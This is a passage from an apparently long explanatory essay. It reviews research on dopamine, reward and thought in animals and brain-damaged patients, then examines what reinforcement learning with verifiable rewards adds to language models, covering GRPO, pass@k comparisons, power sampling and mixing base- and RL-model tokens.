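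In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) found further evidence that dopamine doesn't signal value alone. They presented a cue to animals after a reward. The animals normally learned which reward the cue followed, but they didn't when the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons at the change from reward to cue. The researchers conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal.

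### Learning to repeat yourself

Another dopamine signal seems to teach animals to repeat what they have done, whether or not it was worth doing. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train mice to go to one port after mostly low tones and another after mostly high tones. They measured dopamine in the tail (the back part) of the striatum.

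The signal there rose when a mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body from the recording site. It shrank as the mouse learned which movement it would make after each sound, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards bigger or smaller than expected did not change it significantly. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse did and how strongly it expected to do it.

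When researchers artificially increased the signal during a choice, the mice became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. The mice didn't prefer the place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation doesn't seem to have felt rewarding. Other mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying this area learned the task more slowly and never became as good at it.

A simple version of the rule shows why this signal can't teach the task by itself. Let h be how strongly a mouse expects to go left after a low tone. With a learning rate of 0.1,

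new h = h + 0.1 × (1 − h) if the mouse goes left,

new h = h − 0.1 × h if it goes right.

If h is 0.5, going left raises it to 0.55 and going right lowers it to 0.45. A mouse that chooses at random goes each way equally often, so h stays at 0.5 on average. But if learning from reward already makes the mouse go left 80% of the time, h rises to about 0.8 on average, and the habit then matches the choices that reward produced.

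Greenstreet and colleagues found the same thing in their computer model. The model never learned the task with only the action signal, but it did learn with only the reward signal, and it learned faster with both. In mice, switching off the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

In effect, the mouse imitates its own earlier behaviour. Similarly, the fast policy in LeCun's proposed agent copies plans that its slower system found. The mouse's teaching signal contains no information about value, but the behaviour it teaches does, because the mouse first learned that behaviour through reward. In monkeys, similar habits linking a stimulus to an action have lasted for more than 100 days without reward.

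### Working backwards from a reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue that, contrary to the standard theory, the dopamine signal isn't a prediction error even when an animal is learning about food. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for what might have caused it.

Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 20 of those rings, and food never comes without the bell. An animal looking forward from the bell would expect food only 20% of the time, while one looking back from the food would find that the bell came first every time. The animal looking back also has to compare this with how often the bell rings anyway, because something that is always present would come before the food every time without causing it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in this theory dopamine signals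 how strongly the animal links a cause with its effect.

The theory also predicts that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets 60 rewards in an hour and another gets six, the second should learn about ten times as much from each reward, so both learn about the same amount in the hour. A simple model in which each pairing produces a fixed amount of learning would predict that the mouse with 60 rewards learns much more.

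This result supports the causal theory, but other evidence remains in dispute. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened an animal's response to a cue more when the rewards came without warning than when another cue came before them. They concluded that animals learn by looking forward from cues to rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that looking back from rewards could produce the same result if the animals treated the two cues as similar.

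This dispute is about how the brain uses rewards. In the causal theory, a reward or some other important event still has to start the search for a cause, so the theory gives less support to the idea of learning without reward than the preconditioning results do.

### Mice without dopamine

In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) tested whether mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine could learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze to reach food. If the brain could learn from reward only through dopamine, these mice wouldn't be able to learn the correct turn.

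Mice without dopamine do little unless treated, so a poor score on a learning test might mean only that they didn't try. Robinson and colleagues gave some of these mice caffeine, which made them active without restoring their dopamine. When the researchers restored it with L-dopa on a later day, the mice showed that they had already learned where the food was. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, describes their learning as normal even though their brains contained no dopamine at the time.

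Robinson and colleagues conclude that mice need dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or learn about it. This resembles latent learning, because the mice learned something they didn't fully show until later. But they received food while learning, so the experiment is about reward learning without dopamine, not learning without reward.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine still matters. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* describes mice whose dopamine neurons release less dopamine during rapid firing. These mice took substantially longer than normal mice to learn similar mazes. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that mice without dopamine could again learn actions that earn rewards after researchers restored dopamine to the upper part of the striatum. A mouse may therefore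 be able to learn where food is without dopamine, but need dopamine to learn, or at least to perform, the action that gets the food. The engineered mice may also have developed ways of learning that normal mice rarely use.

### Which kinds of learning need reward

Animals and people can learn what follows what without a reward for getting it right. Rats learn to link neutral sounds, and babies learn to link syllables. There is also good evidence that rats learn the layout of a maze this way, although small rewards are harder to rule out in a maze than in a series of sounds. Children probably learn grammar this way too, at least in that they don't need approval for getting it right. In all these cases, reward may keep the learner listening or exploring, but the learner gets the correct answer from the data.

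Habits are an intermediate case, because repetition can strengthen a habit without reward but strengthens bad habits as readily as good ones. A mouse needs some other way to find the right port before repeating its choice can help.

Learning which of several actions is worth taking requires information about which outcomes are good, but it doesn't always require many rewarded attempts. The rats in Tolman and Honzik's late group needed only a little experience with food because they already knew the maze. But without food or something else they wanted, they had no reason to go to the end of the maze instead of anywhere else. Reward matters most when an animal doesn't know what its actions will do and has nobody to copy.

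Dopamine's involvement in a kind of learning can't show whether that learning needs reward. In rats, dopamine signaled prediction errors about sounds that had no value, and mice without dopamine still learned about food. To show that a dopamine signal carries information about reward, researchers have to change how good an outcome is without changing how predictable it is. Greenstreet and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving mice unexpectedly large or small rewards. The dopamine signal in one part of the striatum changed as a reward prediction error should, but the signal in the tail of the striatum didn't change significantly.

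## Whether expected reward steers what people think

People may need reward to learn but may still be able to think without it afterward, just as DreamerV3, once trained, can play Minecraft without its critic. To show that reward also helps guide thinking, researchers need evidence that expected reward changes what people think about, or how long they keep thinking, after learning. Psychologists have looked for this evidence in healthy people, and neurologists have looked for it in patients with damage to brain areas that process reward.

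### Which options come to mind

Someone deciding what to cook tonight could choose from thousands of dishes but considers only a few. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the US to find out where those few come from. They distinguish two kinds of value. The cached value of steak is how good it has been on average in the past, which a person can recall at once. Its context-specific value is how good it would be tonight, with a vegetarian guest, which a person has to work out.

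In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the doctor's orders. About 66% of these foods scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Of the foods people finally chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. General liking had no significant effect on which food people picked from their own list.

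When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 105 people and also asked how often they ate each food, liking predicted what came to mind nearly three times as strongly as frequency did. This suggests that the foods people like don't come to mind only because they eat them more often.

Ratings still can't show that value causes a thought, so the researchers next assigned the values themselves. They paid people to choose between months of the year, each worth a random number of points from 1 to 12. Then they asked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Participants knew the points no longer mattered, but months that had earned more points were still more likely to come to mind. Among the 324 people in the first version, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%, so a month worth 12 points had roughly 1.4 times the odds of one worth 1 point. The points had no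 detectable effect on which of the months that came to mind people chose.

That is a small effect, and one of the replications only just reached significance. It's also hard to reverse. When 387 people named either the meal they would most want or the one they would least want, liked foods came to mind during the search for a bad meal over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a good one. Some of that gap could arise because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike. A version with months instead of meals, which rules out this explanation, gave a weaker result in the same direction.

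A computer simulation by Morris and colleagues suggests why a mind might work this way. An agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out an action's value in the present context took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. An agent that evaluated every action could act only once, while one that relied only on cached values could act 41 times but often chose badly. Unless the cached values perfectly matched the values in the present context, the agents that earned the most evaluated between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest cached values.

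These experiments show that past reward affects which thoughts arise, but not that the brain evaluates each thought as it occurs, which Byrnes's valence account requires. Earning 12 points for "August" may just have made the word easier to remember, in which case the reward had its effect during learning. The worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, which fits the idea that people notice anything with an extreme value, good or bad.

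Value seems to affect what people think of even when they have nothing to decide. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked 100 people for the first number they thought of for quantities like the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the mean first number fell between the average and ideal estimates, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

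In a later experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called flubbing and saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when more flubbing was healthier and 34 when it was harmful. Participants' estimates of the average differed much less, at 49 and 41. The data best fitted a model in which an amount's chance of coming to mind depended on how common it was multiplied by how good it was. In that model, an amount twice as common as another but a quarter as good would come to mind about half as often.

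But the participants in the experiment were never going to flub, so the health of imaginary hobbyists wasn't a reward for them, unless "reward" covers anything a person approves of. The experiment is good evidence that evaluation shapes thought, but weaker evidence that expected reward does.

### How hard to think

Once something has come to mind, a person can think about it for a second or for an hour. In *The Expected Value of Control* (2013), Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen propose that the brain sets mental effort by weighing its likely payoff against its cost. "Control" here means keeping the mind on a task in spite of habits and distractions. For any kind and amount of effort,

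expected value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of effort,

where the sum covers all the outcomes that might follow, and the probabilities depend on the effort. The brain then selects the effort with the highest total. Shenhav and his colleagues think the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, makes this calculation.

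Suppose a student has answered an exam question and has a 60% chance of being right. A quick check would raise that to 80% and take effort equivalent to 1 mark, while a full check would raise it to 90% and take effort equivalent to 3 marks. If the question is worth 10 marks, not checking has a value of 6, the quick check 8 − 1 = 7 and the full check 9 − 3 = 6, so the student does the quick check. If it is worth 30 marks, the three values are 18, 23 and 24, so the student does the full check. A tired student, for whom each check takes twice the effort, would choose the quick check even at 30 marks, because its value would be 22 and the full check's would be 21.

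The theory could end up fitting any behavior. If a student hands in the paper early, one can always say that the student must have strongly wanted to avoid more effort. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how much people want to avoid effort, which they can do by finding out how much money people will give up to avoid a hard task. If someone likes a hard memory task for €4 as much as an easy one for €2.50, avoiding the extra effort is worth €1.50 to that person.

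In *Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs of cognitive work*, Westbrook, Van Den Bosch and colleagues (2020) had young, healthy people choose between easier and harder mental work. The participants made these choices after a placebo, after methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and after sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The researchers also used brain scans to measure how readily each person's striatum produces dopamine.

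People who produced more dopamine were more willing to do the hard work. Methylphenidate increased willingness, and both it and sulpiride did so more in people who produced less dopamine. Sulpiride is a dopamine blocker, but a low dose can make neurons release more dopamine. According to *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure*, both drugs made people give the money more weight in their decisions. That fits Walton and Bouret's (2019) conclusion in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* that dopamine mainly reflects future reward and is less sensitive to the effort ahead.

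The researchers changed brain chemistry with drugs, so this is better evidence of cause than a scan alone would be. Methylphenidate also acts on noradrenaline, another chemical messenger, so the agreement with sulpiride helps tie the effect to dopamine. But participants chose between whole tasks. A person might use expected reward to decide whether to start a crossword without using it to accept or reject each word.

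The effect can occur without money. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review, reports that people with Parkinson's disease are less likely to avoid demanding mental tasks when they take dopamine medication, even if nobody offers them a reward. But Westbrook, Frank and Cools suggest in *A mosaic of cost–benefit control over cortico-striatal circuitry* that dopamine in the striatum may also signal what else a person could be doing with the time. If so, someone with many attractive alternatives might give up a hard task sooner.

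### Which memories to go over

Much thinking goes back over things that have already happened. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory for places, often repeat the sequence in which they fired along some path, but many times faster and sometimes in reverse. Researchers call this replay. In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018), Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw propose that the most useful memory to replay is the one that would most increase future reward. They calculate its usefulness as

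usefulness = gain × need.

The gain is how much better the animal would choose in that place after learning from the memory. The need is how often it expects to be in that place again, with later visits counting for less.

A rat might turn left at a junction because it expects two pellets on the left and one on the right. If it wanders right one day and finds five, going over that memory would make it turn right in future, for a gain of 5 − 2 = 3 pellets per visit. If it expects about four more visits, the memory's usefulness is 3 × 4 = 12. A memory that would gain it ten pellets per visit, in a maze where it expects only a tenth of a visit, has a usefulness of 1. If the rat had instead gone left and found three pellets rather than the expected two, that memory would be worth nothing in this simple calculation, because the rat turns left anyway.

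Replaying a bad memory can be just as useful. If the rat had found the left arm empty, replaying that memory would lead it to go right, for a gain of 1 − 0 = 1. A mind that replayed memories to increase future reward would therefore replay some unpleasant ones, even without the involuntary attention that Byrnes uses to explain worry.

Mattar and Daw's simulated rats tended to replay paths forwards before setting out and backwards after finding food, as real rats often do. This supports the theory, though researchers had recorded many of these patterns before Mattar and Daw proposed it. The theory describes ideal replay, and a real brain could only approximate it. The gain from replaying a memory depends on what the animal would learn from it, which the animal can't know exactly without replaying the memory first. A brain might instead favour memories of recent surprises, in which case it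 might never compare the expected rewards of its memories.

### Patients whose minds go blank

Brain damage allows a rougher test. If expected reward keeps thought going, people who lose its influence should think less. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who had suffered brain damage from poisoning. After they recovered, their intellectual abilities were normal and they had little or no trouble moving. They did almost nothing on their own, but became active when someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum. The damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, through which much of the basal ganglia's output passes.

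Laplane and Dubois (2001) gave the syndrome its present name in *Auto-Activation Deficit*. Patients may sit in a chair or lie in bed all day, asking no questions but answering them appropriately. They typically report that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. In a passage that thomasr (2002) quotes, Laplane and Dubois call this the "most enigmatic symptom" and report that patients describe their minds as "a total blank".

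These patients can apparently reason well when someone asks them a question, which counts against the idea that every step of reasoning depends on expected reward. They seem instead to have lost whatever starts a train of thought and directs it, and reward could well do both. Byrnes's theory allows for this if a question from another person is enough to make an answer worth thinking about.

That last possibility makes the evidence less decisive. Answering a doctor may itself be rewarding, so a patient who reasons when prompted isn't necessarily reasoning without reward. Many intelligence test items are also short, and the examiner prompts the patient for each one. A better test would be a long problem with many dead ends that the patient works through without encouragement. If reward is needed only to start thinking, the patient should do about as well as anyone else. If it also determines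 which ideas people drop, the patient should stall or stick with a bad idea for too long.

It also isn't clear that the patients have lost reward. *Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment with 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. Both groups were equally good at squeezing a handgrip harder or more gently when told to. In another task, squeezing could win them money, and the patients with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger amounts. Those with auto-activation deficit didn't, although their skin responded to the money just as much, a sign that it still had some emotional effect on them. They seem to register that an outcome is good without being moved to act. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* proposes a similar general model, in which motivation is a separate function between emotion and action.

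The most detailed evidence that restoring the influence of reward can restore initiative comes from one patient. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. His IQ was normal and he wasn't depressed, but after losing his job he didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, yet he never set up his music system after moving flat. He spent most days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

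Adam and colleagues had KD watch a light turn from red to amber to green, and then look at a target as quickly as he could. With t for the time in milliseconds after the green light, the payment in pence was

150 × exp(−t/100),

so an instant response earned £1.50 and one after a quarter of a second only about 12p. An eye movement takes roughly a fifth of a second to prepare. The only way to win much was to start preparing before the light turned green, at the risk of a 10p fine for moving too soon. Healthy people responded early on 42% of trials, but KD did so on only 8%.

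An hour after one dose of L-dopa, KD began to take more chances, and his early responses rose from 14% in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last. The rate fell again during a four-week break from medication. In a second task with no fines, healthy people moved their eyes slightly faster towards the rewarded side. Without medication, KD moved his eyes at the same speed towards both sides, but after L-dopa he was 27 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side. He later took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. He became much livelier in conversation and found a job.

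KD's old behaviour returned during the break, so practice is an unlikely explanation. The treatment affected his sensitivity to reward and his initiative together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, because dopamine drugs act on many parts of the brain. The experimenters measured eye movements, so only his conversation and daily life suggest that he was thinking more. Adam and colleagues warn that other cases of apathy may have other causes. In their 2006 review of apathy, Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois distinguish auto-activation deficit from apathy due to a broken link between emotion and behaviour, and from apathy due to poor planning.

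Lesions rarely affect only one function. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that people with auto-activation deficit often have trouble with planning and self-control as well, although some don't. Most damage to the basal ganglia doesn't produce the syndrome. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, abulia, a similar loss of initiative, occurred in only 28% of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, and 10% of those with damage to the neighbouring lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus. Doctors describe the rare patients with striking symptoms, so a theory based on a few dozen of them may depend on unnoticed details of their injuries.

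The blankness may not be complete. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) reports that some patients who had no thoughts of their own by day still described dreams when researchers woke them from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. The researchers think signals from lower parts of the brain set off these dreams. If so, the cortex can produce a train of thought without the circuit these patients have lost, as long as something else starts it.

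### Reasoning without reaching a decision

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's best-known patient, called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), had almost the opposite problem. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour from behind his forehead, along with damaged frontal lobe tissue. Elliot still had a high IQ and a good memory, and could talk sensibly about politics and business. But at work he might spend an afternoon considering how best to sort some documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture and went bankrupt.

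In the laboratory, Elliot could think of many ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict the results of each. After one session he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He spoke of his own misfortunes without distress, and Damasio concluded that he had lost the feelings that normally mark some options as good and others as bad. On Carruthers's account of intuitive decisions, such a person could imagine both the swim and the nap but wouldn't feel better about one than the other.

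Damasio describes another patient with similar damage who was offered two dates for his next appointment. For almost half an hour he compared them, considering other engagements and the likely weather, until Damasio told him to come on the second date. He agreed at once. Both dates were probably fine, and most people would have picked one within seconds. In terms of the expected value of control, he failed to notice that further thought was no longer worth the effort. This suggests that reward helps people stop thinking as well as start. It also shows that much reasoning can survive without that help.

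Damasio's explanation is less secure than his description. He and his colleagues tested it with a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept choosing from the bad decks, apparently because they had no bad feeling about them. But Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah showed in 2005 that such patients did about as well as healthy people when the losses came early. Perhaps the patients could learn from losses but had trouble giving up a deck that had paid well at first. Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, say that earlier evidence on how damage to this part of the brain affects motivation and emotion was scant and often conflicting.

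In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, recalled reading about a case much like Elliot's, in which a man lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions do for people what a value function does in RL, and said that value functions were not prominent in how developers were training AI.

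Sutskever thought value functions should play a bigger role. A model that spends a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem may realise that the approach is hopeless. With a good value function, it could learn from this straight away, without waiting to see whether its final answer was right. But he also said that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. He was arguing that value functions would make learning efficient, and did not claim that intelligence requires them.

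Elliot's case is weak evidence of what an AI without a value function would be like. His feelings had guided him for decades before the operation, so his case is evidence about how a developed mind works and tells us little about how to train one. His indecision also needn't affect a language model, because the software picks a next token even when the alternatives are almost equally likely. A model that had learned from the writing of decisive people might sound decisive too. The more worrying resemblance is to Elliot's business venture, in which he could explain sensibly what might happen but chose badly anyway.

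## What reward adds to a language model trained on prediction

Researchers can study what rewards add to a language model by testing the same model before and after it learns from them. A base model usually solves more mathematics and programming problems after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers disagree about whether the rewards teach the model anything new or mainly make it use what it had already learned from text.

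### How a model learns from checked answers

In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

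Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer.

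GRPO applies the same reward signal to every token in an answer. If a right answer includes a mistake that the model later corrected, training makes the mistake more likely too. An older method, PPO, trains a critic, a second model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones. But the critic is often about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of computation (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average reward.

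If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

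1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures about 99% of the time when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and less than 1% when p is 0.001. RLVR therefore can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, and it learns very slowly from one that the model almost never solves. The model may still get better at such problems by practising on easier ones.

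### When the base model catches up

RLVR strengthens answers that the model already produces, so it might not make any new problems solvable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, while the RL model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the RL model averages 45% and the base model averages 16%. Over 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the RL model solves only one.

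Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

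With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

A model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the worked answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It then solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which training with reward had not achieved. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so the copied ability may still have depended on reward.

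In later experiments, RLVR improved success on the first attempt, but its effect over many attempts varied. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on school-level problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that RLVR mostly brought out existing ability, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems with enough attempts.

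A high pass@256 is useful only if there is a way to identify which of the 256 answers is right. In these experiments, a program does this by comparing each answer with the known correct one. A base model that relies on such a program still needs the equivalent of a reward when it is used, even though it learned without one. RLVR does this checking during training, so the user can ask just once.

### What a better first attempt consists of

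Sometimes a model scores higher after RL only because it finishes its answer before reaching the token limit. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. Yang divided each change in score into three parts: finishing within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts.

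With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where RL had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and the RL models scored 68%. When Yang let the starting models write up to 64,000 tokens, they scored 80% on the same problems, so they had needed more tokens rather than more knowledge.

When the starting model already had enough space, the gain came mostly from reliability. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. Only about five (3.5%) held up when Yang reran the models or read their answers.

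All 20 starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, partly by imitating stronger models. Yang's results therefore show what extra reward adds to a model that may already have benefited from the rewards used to train another model. A base model trained only on human text might gain more from RL.

### Making good answers more likely without training

If RLVR mainly makes a model's best answers more likely, a different way of drawing answers from the base model might have the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

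Suppose a model can answer only "ab", with probability 0.44, or "ba" or "bb", with probability 0.28 each. Squaring these probabilities gives about 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078. Dividing by their total of 0.350 gives about 55%, 22% and 22%. With a power of 4 instead of 2, which Karan and Du used in their experiments, "ab" would get 75%.

The usual way to make a model's output less random is to lower its "temperature", which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. In the example, the first letter is "a" with probability 44% and "b" with probability 56%. Squaring and rescaling changes these to 38% and 62%, so "ab", the most probable answer, becomes less likely. The letter "b" is the more likely first letter only because two answers begin with it. Power sampling avoids this problem by comparing complete answers.

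No computer can list every possible answer a thousand tokens long, so Karan and Du's program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It usually keeps whichever version is more probable under the base model. It attempts ten such rewrites for every 192 tokens, so on competition mathematics it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

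The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics, were close to those of RL:

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

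On mathematics, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from RL. It did better than RL on programming, which the RL training hadn't included. But lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% of the mathematics gain. In this experiment, much of what RL seemed to add came from making the model less random.

Power sampling treats an answer's log-probability as its reward in the formula that links rewards to reweighted probabilities, and never checks whether the answer is right. This should help when the model's most probable answers tend to be right.

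Other researchers have since made the method much faster. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates many candidate answers at once, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons. On mathematics problems with one model, it took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the original. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites answers mainly at points where the model is unsure of the next token, and reports speeds up to 12.6 times those of the original.

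### Harder problems

These experiments used tests on which the base model already does fairly well. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The base model, with 4 billion parameters, got 10.0% right on its first attempt, and 19.3% after RL.

Power sampling brought no consistent gain on these problems. On the 2024 problems it got 9.6% right, while always taking the most probable token got 16.7%. On the 2025 problems the two methods were about equal. Even on the easier MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from RL. This figure is low partly because Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a lowered temperature, which had already captured some of the benefit.

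Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it. The researchers tried one main set-up, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, so a better-tuned version might do better. But the most probable answer to a hard problem is often wrong, and sharpening then makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

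### Borrowing 4% of the words

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model and the RL model write answers together. When both models had the same first choice for the next token, the base model sampled the token as usual. When their first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the RL model supplied its first choice instead. This mixture got 18.4% of the problems right on a single attempt, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

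The first borrowed word was always "Alright", which the RL model uses to start its answers. When the base model had to start with "Alright" but generated the rest itself, it got 13.2% right, achieving 35% of the gain. Presumably "Alright" makes the base model predict text by someone about to work through a problem carefully.

The later borrowed words added another 5.2 percentage points. In successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary changes of wording. Few involved words such as "Wait", which people often take as a sign that a model is checking itself. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its score to 4.5%, although the RL model writes the word nearly six times per answer. RL seems to have taught the model when to stop and check, which a simple rule can't reproduce.

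A 4% share is also a substantial contribution. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, and it chose each one based on all the text before it. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. The base model therefore needed the RL model's choices as well as the locations of the decisions.

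The mixture did especially well over many attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The figures for one attempt differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run. The RL model solved about as many problems in one attempt as the base model did in four, but by 256 attempts it had lost its lead, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved significantly more problems than the RL model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

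Choosing at random between complete answers from the two models, with the RL model writing 92% of them, solved only 61.5% of the problems. The benefit came from combining the two models within an answer. RL had made the model's answers much more alike, and the mixture kept more of the base model's variety. The number of problems an RL model solves by itself can therefore understate how useful its choices are.

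### Problems that the base model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that the base model failed 256 times and finds that ordinary RLVR makes some of them solvable. As training continues, the model loses the ability to solve other problems, so its average score can fall even while it learns to solve new ones.

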